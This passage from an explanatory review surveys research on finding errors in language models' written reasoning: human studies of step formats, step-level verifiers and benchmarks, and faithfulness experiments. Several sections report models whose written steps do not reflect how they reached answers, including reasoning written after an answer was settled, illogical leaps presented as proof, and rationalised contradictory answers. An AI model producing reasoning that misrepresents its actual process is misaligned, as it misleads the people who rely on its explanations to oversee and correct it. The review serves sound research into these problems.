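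| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students with any of the three interactive formats did significantly better than those with plain text, both at judging solutions and at locating errors. Students did best with the graph, but the interactive formats did not differ significantly in how often students judged solutions correctly. Stepped text, which introduces no new notation, improved students' success at locating errors by 13 percentage points, compared with 19 for the graph, so much of the benefit may come from the layout and the buttons. The experiment can't fully separate their effect from that of explicit structure, because all three interactive formats included a list of quantities beside the problem, which is itself a simple intermediate structure.

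The verdicts alone are a weak measure because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover nine kinds of error without tiring the students. Whether students located the faulty step is more informative, because a random guess among four to seven steps is right at most a quarter of the time.

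Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for the overall tests of verdicts, localisation and time. Three different measures are unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably misprints. The comparisons between pairs of formats are reported separately and favour the interactive formats, though the results for stepped text are only just significant (p = 0.047 for verdicts and 0.045 for localisation). None of the pairwise differences in time was significant.

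Zhou and colleagues also compared the formats on each kind of error separately and found no significant differences. But each format had only about 31 students, who each saw one example of each kind, so only a very large difference would have been significant. It remains unknown whether a graph helps more with a missing step than with a wrong sum.

The students had advantages that other readers may lack. They could solve grade-school problems themselves and compare results, and each planted error sat in an otherwise sound solution. In Hegde's study of a small model, by contrast, most of the failed solutions had no correct opening steps. No group of students saw the answers without steps, so the student study compares ways of showing steps and doesn't measure how much the steps help.

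### When readers can't solve the problem themselves

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include an answer-only group. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most of them would have struggled to solve, taken from a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The table shows the share of answers each group accepted; the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

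| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written steps | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of those steps | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the written steps accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the study calls "false trust", was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and was 41.9% in the group that read the full steps. These results are more favorable to written steps than the study's conclusion that the steps persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right.

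The steps didn't help people find errors, though, since those who read them still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the arguments for and against lowered this share noticeably, by six points. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even this difference could be due to chance.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer harm from explanations in a study of general-knowledge questions. People who saw an explanation relied more on the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But when the explanation contained inconsistencies, they were less likely to rely on a wrong answer than if they had seen no explanation. Readers can notice a contradiction, like the −30 pages in Jo's reading problem, but a wrong solution that is consistent throughout contains none.

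Some faults are also easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing premise. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations. Confident wording, such as "clear" or "without doubt", reduced the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording.

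Moral judgements are very different from arithmetic, so these percentages may not apply to it. But a missing premise, like the whole-number requirement in the bus problem, leaves no false line for a reader to find.

### How programs check steps

Step-level verifiers, which are programs that check a solution step by step, come in two main kinds. A process reward model is a neural network that reads the problem and the steps so far and scores the latest step. Software then picks the first step that scores below a threshold as the faulty one. A critic is a general-purpose language model told to review a solution and return the number of the first wrong step. It can write out its reasoning before it answers.

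An example from *ProcessBench*, the 2024 test of error-finding, shows why that helps. The task is to find a number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solver correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then uses the false formula cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which turns 208° into −28° and then 28°. The critic QwQ-32B-Preview tested the formula with 30°, found that the cosines of 150° and 30° have opposite signs, and correctly identified this step as the faulty one. The correct answer is 152, but 28 is also between 0 and 180, so a plausibility check on the answer would not have caught the error.

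A process reward model must learn from many labelled steps. People can supply the labels, as they did for PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 step labels for solutions to MATH problems. A cheaper method is to have a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and use the share of completions that reach the right answer as the label. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other sources and derives its own labels from a network's internal activity.

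False positives can make labels from completed solutions wrong. In Jo's problem, a model that continues from the line 60 − 90 = −30 may well drop the minus sign and reach the correct 4 hours, and the method would then label the faulty line as good. The labels also depend on which model completes the solutions, because a strong model may recover from a mistake that a weak one would carry through to the end.

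Even specialists seem to find it hard to agree on where a solution first goes wrong. *ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from GSM8K to mathematical olympiads. Up to five experts with doctoral-level training examined each solution until three agreed on the first error. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, even though the experts had reference solutions. Among the remaining faulty solutions from the hardest collection, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%.

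The score is F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier correctly identifies the faulty step and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it approves. A verifier that approves every solution scores 0 because *a* = 0. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, located 28.2% of the errors in the hardest collection and approved 90.5% of the sound solutions, for a score of 43.0.

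In the original results, OpenAI's o1-mini and GPT-4o, both used as critics, averaged 87.9 and 61.9 across the four collections. The best process reward model trained on human labels scored 56.5, and one trained on completed solutions scored 31.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that human step labels remain particularly important for this test and that a model trained on automatically derived labels scored very low.

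### Reading ahead

Most process reward models score each step using only that step and the ones before it, which is one reason they can mark the wrong step as the error. Suppose a solver of the bus problem writes "Perhaps three buses are enough" and then "That leaves 10 pupils behind, so the school needs a fourth". A verifier given only the first sentence may mark it as the error, but with both sentences it can identify the first as a guess that the solver corrected.

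Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a verifier that also receives the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. For each step, it writes a short analysis of whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps make reasonable use of it, whether it is correct in itself and whether it serves the original question. In one comparison, a verifier without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in the rest. When the verifier had the later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases.

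The larger version of GPRM, with 14 billion parameters, averages 75.8 on *ProcessBench*, well above the process reward models of 2024 but below o1-mini's 87.9. The published comparison includes no frontier models from 2026, which may well do better than any of these.

Reading ahead helps readers find an error when the solver later takes back a doubtful step. But it can also mislead them, because a wrong step can look well supported when later steps rely on it.

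### Harder solutions

The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from models that are weak by current standards. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from three frontier models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without enough justification.

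With the same kind of score, GPT-5 reached 89.5 at telling fully correct solutions from faulty ones, but 69.7 at identifying the first wrong step. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters fell from 78.3 on *ProcessBench* to 37.3. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers marked almost every step as correct. Judging from its scores, Llama 3.3 70B approved about 98% of the sound solutions and located about 1% of the errors.

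The gap in GPT-5's scores resembles the one in *MR-GSM8K*, where GPT-4-Turbo recognised most faulty solutions but located the first error in only about half of them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats judging final answers and finding faulty steps as separate properties and recommends reporting both.

### A step that does not follow

When a model's errors arise naturally, people can disagree about which step is the first wrong one. Mittal and Arike (2026) avoided this problem in *C2-Faith* by planting errors. They took 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human markers had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step from the middle of each. The new step kept the mathematical style but no longer followed from the steps before it.

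Some of the changes are small. For example, "Add 19*x" becomes "subtract 19*x", and "5! = 120" becomes "4! = 24". The second is a good test because 4! is 24, so a program that checks only the arithmetic would accept the new line. To find the error, a reader has to remember that the problem called for 5!.

Three language models then read the complete solutions and either named the inconsistent step or reported that there was none. Mittal and Arike also gave the models the original solutions to measure false alarms.

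| Judge | Reported a flaw in an altered solution | Named the exact step | Reported a flaw in an unaltered solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

The high rates in the first column are less impressive when compared with the last column, because a judge that reports a flaw in half of all sound solutions will also "detect" many real flaws by accident. How reliable an alarm is also depends on how common flaws are. At these rates, if one solution in ten were faulty, o4-mini would raise about four false alarms for every genuine one. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the human markers missed, but that is unlikely to explain so many.

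The exact step is harder to guess, since a typical solution had 13 steps. When the judges missed the altered step, they were often close. Of the flaws they reported, 76% to 81% were within two steps of the right place, and on average they pointed too early. A person could use these reports to narrow the search, but a program that automatically rewrote the reported step would often replace a correct one.

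The judges did better when Mittal and Arike showed them only the solution up to the altered step and asked whether that last step followed. They caught between 82.7% and 94.7% of the alterations, and the false alarm rate fell to 10.4% for o4-mini, 11.4% for GPT-4.1 and 29.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. But if a judge checked every step of a 13-step solution this way, with a 10.4% chance of a false alarm at each step and independent mistakes, about three quarters of sound solutions would still be flagged at least once.

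The altered steps that o4-mini caught had an average mathematical symbol density of 0.235, compared with 0.139 for those it accepted. A judge can compare a symbol or number with earlier lines, but may accept a sentence because it sounds reasonable. This is a correlation, and Mittal and Arike didn't rewrite the same step in both forms, but it is some evidence that a more formal structure, such as an equation, makes a fault easier for a program to find.

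The judges had difficulty with missing steps, as Park and colleagues' readers did. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle part of each solution and had the judges rate its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3, whereas GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see the complete solution and the list of deleted steps. The exact size of the overestimate is uncertain because that reference rating comes from a model, not a person. The judges are all older models, and each task had a single fixed prompt, so newer models or better instructions might improve the results.

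### The shape of an argument

A graph helped students find errors, and a program might be able to use one too. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called CoT2Graph, in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*. They collected written steps from three small reasoning models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

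The method first cuts the text at words such as "therefore", "however" and "wait". For one of the models, this gave about 62 steps per question. A language model then reads every pair of steps, of which there are 1,891 when a text has 62 steps, and labels how the earlier step contributes to the later one. The earlier step may be a premise, background knowledge, or something the later step comments on, checks or repeats, or the two may be unrelated. The language model also rates the strength of the connection from 0 to 10. The program then merges repeated steps and produces a graph with a point for each step and an arrow for each connection.

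A second neural network predicts from this graph whether the final answer is right. It receives the position of each step, the number of arrows into and out of it, and the type and strength of each arrow, but none of the words. Its predictions were correct for 70.5%, 65.4% and 64.8% of the solutions from the three models. A simple predictor that used only the length of the reasoning was correct for 65.9%, 57.6% and 61.4%, so using the graph raised accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points.

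Banfi and colleagues also examined which steps most influenced the network's predictions. When it predicted a right answer, the most influential steps were mainly in the first quarter of the reasoning, where the models set out the problem and planned their approach. When it predicted a wrong answer, they were more often middle steps that drew on many earlier ones. This describes how the predictor works, and as Banfi and colleagues note, it doesn't establish that those steps caused the error. Like the warning signs in EDCIM, the 2025 method for correcting equations, a graph with many links between steps may partly reflect how hard the question was.

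Such a predictor can still help choose among several attempts. On 600 questions from another collection, MMLU-Pro, picking the best-rated of five attempts raised one model's accuracy from 43.2% to 54.5%. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have given 68.3%.

The graph was far less useful for finding the faulty step. Banfi and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini label each step independently as correct, partly wrong or wrong, then trained a network to predict these labels from the graph. The network identified only 7.0% of the partly wrong steps and 7.9% of the wrong ones. The same kind of network identified 66.5% of redundant steps, which repeat earlier information.

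The bus problem shows why these results differ so much. Suppose a solver writes "130 ÷ 40 = 4.25" instead of "130 ÷ 40 = 3.25" and then rounds up. The division is still the second step, uses the same two numbers from the first, and feeds into the rounding. If the arrows stay the same, the two solutions have identical graphs, and any program that receives only the graph must classify them the same way. Redundancy is different because it concerns the relation between two steps, which the arrows record.

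A wrong calculation can leave indirect signs, such as the solver going back after a strange result. Banfi and colleagues found that wrong steps more often appeared before something they depended on. But these signs were evidently too weak for the network to use. It may also have learned to favour the label "correct" if most steps in its training data were correct.

The graphs in Zhou and colleagues' study did not have this limitation, because the students could read what was in them. A student who saw boxes for 130 and 40 and a result of 4.25 could use the arrows to find the two numbers, but would catch the mistake by redoing the division.

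## Did the written steps produce the answer?

Whether a false step caused a wrong answer depends on how the solver got from the text to the answer. That process is different when the text is a program that a computer runs than when it is prose.

When a language model writes a program or equation and a computer runs or solves it, the program or equation produces the answer, so a wrong number in a line that the result depends on is a cause of the wrong result. But that doesn't explain why the model wrote 50 instead of 40, or why it chose to divide. And if the model writes code and states a result without the code being run, there is no guarantee that the code produced the result, just as with steps written in words.

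Steps written in prose can't be run, as code can, to see whether they produce the answer. The model can also use the question directly when it answers, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how much the steps contribute.

### Altering a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, had a model solve a problem, changed one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. In one example, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, for a total of 8. In the altered step, she buys 7 more, for a total of 12. The model may still answer 8 without mentioning the change, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It may point out that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, and correct the total. Or it may continue from 12 and give a wrong answer. Only this last outcome is evidence that the written step determined the result.

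The main model tested was Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. On GSM8K, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations. On multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same kind of alteration did so in 64.5%. This is likely because the model can easily redo a short sum from the question, but in a long calculation it relies on the intermediate results it has already written.

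Jia and Mu also inserted false statements written in words, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. The table shows how often each kind of alteration led to a wrong answer.

| Alteration | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False statement in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

They conclude that the difficulty of the task matters far more than the kind of alteration, and attribute to difficulty 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains. But their table shows that the kind of alteration can also matter a lot. In multistep arithmetic, a changed number led to wrong answers 46 percentage points more often than a false statement did. The rate of wrong answers after a changed number was 64.5% in that task, compared with 16.2% in counting objects and 18.9% in evaluating logical expressions, two other tasks from the same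 collection. Every step in multistep arithmetic is a calculation, so the rate may be much lower in other hard tasks.

The size of the change made little difference. Adding 1 to a number did about as much harm as doubling it. The position of the change mattered more. Across all tasks, changes a quarter of the way through a solution led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for changes three quarters of the way through.

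Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern as Gemma, giving wrong answers in 12.4% of continuations on GSM8K and about 78% on multistep arithmetic. A small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length was more resistant, with wrong answers in 5.1% of continuations on GSM8K and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard as a whole. Jia and Mu suggest that its training encouraged a habit of checking. They did not test any model with 70 billion parameters or more.

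The 3.9% shows that the model can manage without a particular step in an easy solution, but not that the step went unused. The model may well have used 5 + 3 = 8 the first time and worked it out again when the alteration removed it. The test also can't reliably distinguish ignoring an error from correcting it silently. When Jia and Mu changed the instructions for the language model that labelled the continuations, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, although the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

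Jia and Mu used only problems the model had first answered correctly, which is a more serious limit for diagnosing errors. They kept 7,691 of 11,390 problems, all with solutions of at least three steps. The model had already reached the right answer to these problems, so it had a correct solution to return to after a false step. When a model fails on its own, it may have no such alternative, and a false step could then have more influence than these rates suggest. The increase with difficulty supports this, since models fail mostly on problems that are hard for them. But this is an extrapolation, and the experiment provides little direct evidence about failed solutions.

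### Other tests, different figures

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, got quite different results on GSM8K. They took the opening steps of GSM8K's worked solutions, put a wrong result into one equation and asked 13 models to finish them. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many from a friend and then gives away half of what he has. The altered solution gives 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27, when the correct answer is 28.

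| Model | Correct opening steps | Wrong result in the opening steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The larger models mostly recovered. Each test had 100 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the small models' losses are far too large to be chance.

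Both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Its score fell by 35 points in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiment, whereas only 12.4% of Jia and Mu's GSM8K continuations ended in a wrong answer. The problems come from the same collection, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap may arise because Jia and Mu altered the model's own solution, while Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied someone else's and asked the model to complete it. A model may build on a solution because it was supplied with the request. If so, how strongly a step constrains the answer depends partly on where the step comes from, and neither experiment's rate applies to ordinary use.

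Some continuations made the recovery visible. In another problem, the altered text gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash described this as a typo, calculated 33 and reached the right answer. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and also calculated 33, but never mentioned the 89. A reader could locate the error from Gemini's reply, but would learn from Mistral's only that there might be one.

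The researchers also deleted some of the steps and asked the models for the final answer immediately. Average accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 93.0%, and most of the larger models lost no accuracy. A capable model can therefore do without much of the text in a solution to a grade-school problem.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured confidence instead of counting wrong answers. They took the score that the model gives the right answer as its next token, minus that of the best wrong one, and adjusted this for how widely the model's scores usually vary. They then altered one step, removed the steps after it and calculated how much of this margin was lost:

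loss = 100 × (original margin − margin after alteration) ÷ |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the loss is 75%. A negative loss means the model became more confident in the right answer after the alteration.

On GSM8K, the average loss was above 96% for two of the three models and 61.5% for Gemma-2-9B. The same Gemma model gave a wrong answer in only 3.9% of Jia and Mu's continuations. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues measured the model's confidence at the cut, while Jia and Mu let it write more steps first. Without the rest of its solution, a model may be unsure of the answer but still able to reach it in two more lines. Much of the 61.5% may therefore reflect the missing steps instead of the false one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss is also ambiguous, since the altered step may be unimportant or the steps before it may already have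 been enough.

The "decay" in their title occurs after what they call the reasoning horizon, the step that causes the largest average loss when altered. They place it 70–85% of the way through a solution and argue that later steps have little effect or even a harmful one. Their detailed results are less regular. On GSM8K, the horizon was at step 5 or 6 of 8. On PrOntoQA, a set of 16-step logic puzzles, it was at the last step for two of the three models, which left no later steps where decay could occur.

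Gemma behaved differently on those puzzles. It answered 99% of them correctly, yet its average loss was −52.5%, which means that altering and cutting short the reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Gemma's answers probably did not come from those written steps.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

If a model has already settled on an answer, the steps it writes afterward can't have produced it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut off the written reasoning at many points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity at each point, and had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer. They call the reasoning performative when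 the final answer is predictable well before the text gives any sign of it.

On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, a probe of DeepSeek-R1's internal activations could often predict its answer well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, the answer became predictable at about the same rate as the text revealed it. The measured difference between the two rates was 0.417 on the recall test and 0.012 on the science test, where 0 means that they rise together. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable gap remained even on the hard questions. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the text on the recall test and 30% on the science test, with similar accuracy.

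Backtracking and sudden realisations, marked by remarks such as "wait", occurred almost exclusively in responses where the predicted answer also shifted a lot. It was less clear whether the shift came at the same moment as the remark. A "wait" therefore suggests that the model was uncertain somewhere in the response, but not necessarily at that line.

These were multiple-choice questions with four options, which makes early commitment easier than in a problem whose answer could be any number. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven sets of problems, including mathematics. After each written step, they used the model's internal activity to estimate the probability it assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if the estimate was above 30%. They then checked whether the correct answer had already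 appeared in the text. The two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and on 52.6% to 73.8% of steps for competition problems from MATH.

In 58.0% of the recorded mismatches, the internal estimate had stopped moving while the text still read like deliberation. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. Cutting the solution at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. The steps were hard to recognise from the text alone, and three language models given only the text put 82% of the cases they classified into a different category.

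This gives a reader some reason to discount a false step late in an otherwise correct solution. It is less useful for wrong answers, because the estimate tracks the probability of the *correct* answer. If a model settles early on 3 buses when the answer is 4, the method will show only that the probability of 4 stayed low. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts the model's final answer, right or wrong, so it could in principle be used on failures too.

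### Which steps changed the outcome?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without altering any text. They borrowed a quantity called *advantage* from reinforcement learning, a method of training programs by reward. Let *s* be the problem and all the steps so far, and *a* the next step. V(*s*) is the chance that the model reaches a particular final answer if it continues from *s*. Q(*s*, *a*) is the same chance once it has also written *a*. The advantage of the step is the difference:

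A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

To estimate these chances, the researchers had the model continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached the answer. In most of their analyses, this was the model's original answer, right or wrong, so the method also works for failed solutions.

Their main example is a long solution to a competition geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences read like routine self-checking. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct. The second exposed a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. With 50 continuations, that means roughly 47 reach the answer instead of 26, an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

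Steps like this are rare. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified in solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to problems ranging from GSM8K to the AIME, with its longer "thinking" mode off. A consequential step appeared in fewer solutions on easy collections than on hard ones, which fits Jia and Mu's results.

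Wrong solutions are the most informative for diagnosis. With thinking mode off, Qwen models of three sizes were already set on their eventual wrong answer at the first step in only 1–3% of cases. For the smallest model with thinking mode on, the figure was 12.4%. So most wrong answers took shape while the model was writing. This doesn't show that the reasoning led to them, because there are many possible wrong answers and any particular one will usually be improbable at the start. In wrong solutions, steps that stated the final answer were consequential more often than any other kind. Du and colleagues infer that the model without thinking mode often made up an answer at the end instead of working towards it. If so, an earlier false step may have had nothing to do with the final answer.

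Language models that had not been trained for the task did poorly at identifying the consequential steps from the text. Du and colleagues then trained critics on the measured values, and these did much better on wrong solutions than on right ones. Among the 0.5% of steps with the highest predicted importance, 55–60% of those in wrong solutions were consequential, about as many as the noise in the measurements allowed, compared with 8–16% of those in right solutions. The researchers caution that the good result may be partly spurious, because a critic can do well on wrong solutions by pointing to the line with the final answer. Such a critic finds where the outcome became fixed, which may be some distance from the mistake that a person would want to correct.

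Advantage can also be close to zero for a mistake that a solver makes every time. Suppose that in 5 of 50 attempts at the bus problem, a solver gives the wrong answer, 3. In one of those five it writes "Each bus holds 50 pupils", and 48 of 50 continuations from that line end in 3. The advantage is 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86, which is strong evidence that the misreading led to the wrong answer. Now suppose that another solver misreads the number every time. It answers 3 in nearly every attempt, whether or not it has written the line yet, so the advantage is close to zero even though the line contains the only mistake. Du and colleagues note that the same can happen with correct steps. A strong model that always evaluates part of a logical expression correctly gains no advantage from writing it down, although the answer logically depends on it.

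The method also takes a lot of computation, since a solution with 300 steps requires 15,000 continuations. Someone who already suspects one step needs only the continuations from just before and just after it, and could run many more from each of those two points.

### Leaps that the text does not mention

Some solutions contain a step that can't have led to the answer by valid reasoning, whatever its measured effect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports such steps in language models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students. The model reaches a correct conclusion through clearly illogical reasoning and presents it as proved. These solutions are false positives, but the paper calls a leap an unfaithful shortcut only if the model also doesn't acknowledge it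 anywhere in the solution and classifies the step as illogical when asked about it separately.

Asking the model separately whether the step is valid helps to rule out a simple mathematical mistake. If the model judges the step valid, it has made such a mistake, and its text could still be an accurate record of a bad argument. If it rejects the step, that explanation is less convincing but still possible, since a model can judge a step better when it has nothing else to do. Yang and Wang's models, for example, rejected impossible beam designs more reliably when asked only about feasibility. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. It may have been memorized, which was also a possible explanation for the "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues studied.

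In another experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, the first question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. One of its explanations was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern, which is correct. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 attempts, and one explanation was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, but if the model had applied the first one consistently, it would have answered yes to the second question.

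The share of pairs with a systematic contradiction of this kind ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now old. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations in such a pair would have had no reason to doubt it. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models leaned towards yes or no for a given type of question and then wrote reasons to match. They concede that the wording of a question might instead affect which facts a model recalls. They therefore say that their tests measure behaviour, and that consistent answers are necessary for faithful reasoning but don't prove it.

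### Are written steps explanations?

Results like these have led to a dispute over what written steps can explain, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) calls the science "far from settled". The sceptical case is in the title of a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set out what the steps would have to do to count as a faithful explanation of an answer:

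- Each step makes a difference to the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other, unstated reason.
- The steps include every important cause.
- The reasoning is sound, although Barez and colleagues don't strictly require this.

A right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres can illustrate two ways that written steps fail to explain an answer. The third side is 13, so the perimeter is 30. If the question also contains a false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies the 32 without mentioning the hint, the steps omit the reason for the wrong answer. If the model instead calculates the third side as 16 but later adds 13 and gets 30, something it didn't write down must have supplied the 13, because following the written steps literally would give 33.

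Barez and colleagues also sampled 1,000 recent papers that mention chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument relied on the written steps as an account of the model's internal computation. Their examples include diagnosing a model's errors by reading its steps. The percentage is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the papers using excerpts.

The main reply is that steps matter when a task requires them. A model that can't solve a problem in one go has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the computation. Jia and Mu's multistep arithmetic and DeepSeek-R1's behaviour on the science questions both support this. Barez and colleagues largely accept the reply and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task instead of assuming it is always absent.

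An improvement from writing steps doesn't prove that the model used the content of the steps. Some models also solve more problems when they are allowed to produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer, because the extra tokens give the network more opportunity to compute. Jia and Mu's experiment avoids this problem, at least for arithmetic. The altered solutions still contained a written step in the same place, and changing a number in it was enough to change most of the answers.

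Li and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the reply. Written steps tended to improve accuracy most on tasks where their timing least matched the internal estimate. But the correlation was moderate (−0.42), much of it came from one set of planning puzzles, and it was no longer significant when the researchers compared ranks instead of values. Even if the correlation is real, steps can be useful to a model without showing when it arrived at the answer.

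Another objection is that the sceptics ask too much. People also give tidy reasons for conclusions they reached in some other way, and nobody requires a pupil's written solution to match the pupil's actual thinking. Barez and colleagues respond that in critical fields, people's accounts can be checked against documents and other evidence, while readers often accept a model's steps without checking them. They also require the steps to mention only the important causes, not every internal operation.

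For someone diagnosing an error, most of the disagreement is about that last requirement. In a hard calculation, a false number in the text may well have produced the wrong answer, and the reply to the sceptics is then correct on that point. But the text may still leave out what caused the false number, as with the misread 50 in the bus problem.

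## What do a model's internal computations add?

When the written steps omit the cause of a mistake, the cause must be in the calculations the network performs for each token. Researchers with access to a model can record all of these calculations, but they consist of a huge number of values that mean little individually. To diagnose an error from these values, researchers have to find patterns that indicate that a step is wrong, which step it is, or what caused it.

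A model's written explanation can differ greatly from the computation that produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The network used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other found only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

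The model's explanation, carrying the one, is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so a reader would find nothing wrong with it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. The difference would matter if the model had answered 85 because its rough estimate of the sum was ten too low. Someone who trusted the explanation would suspect a forgotten carry, although the model doesn't carry when it adds.

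The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the example provides little evidence about steps written beforehand. But those steps also contain small calculations, such as 130 ÷ 40 = 3.25, that a network may do without writing any intermediate steps. Other models also use methods unlike the schoolbook one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.

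### Tracing influence through the network

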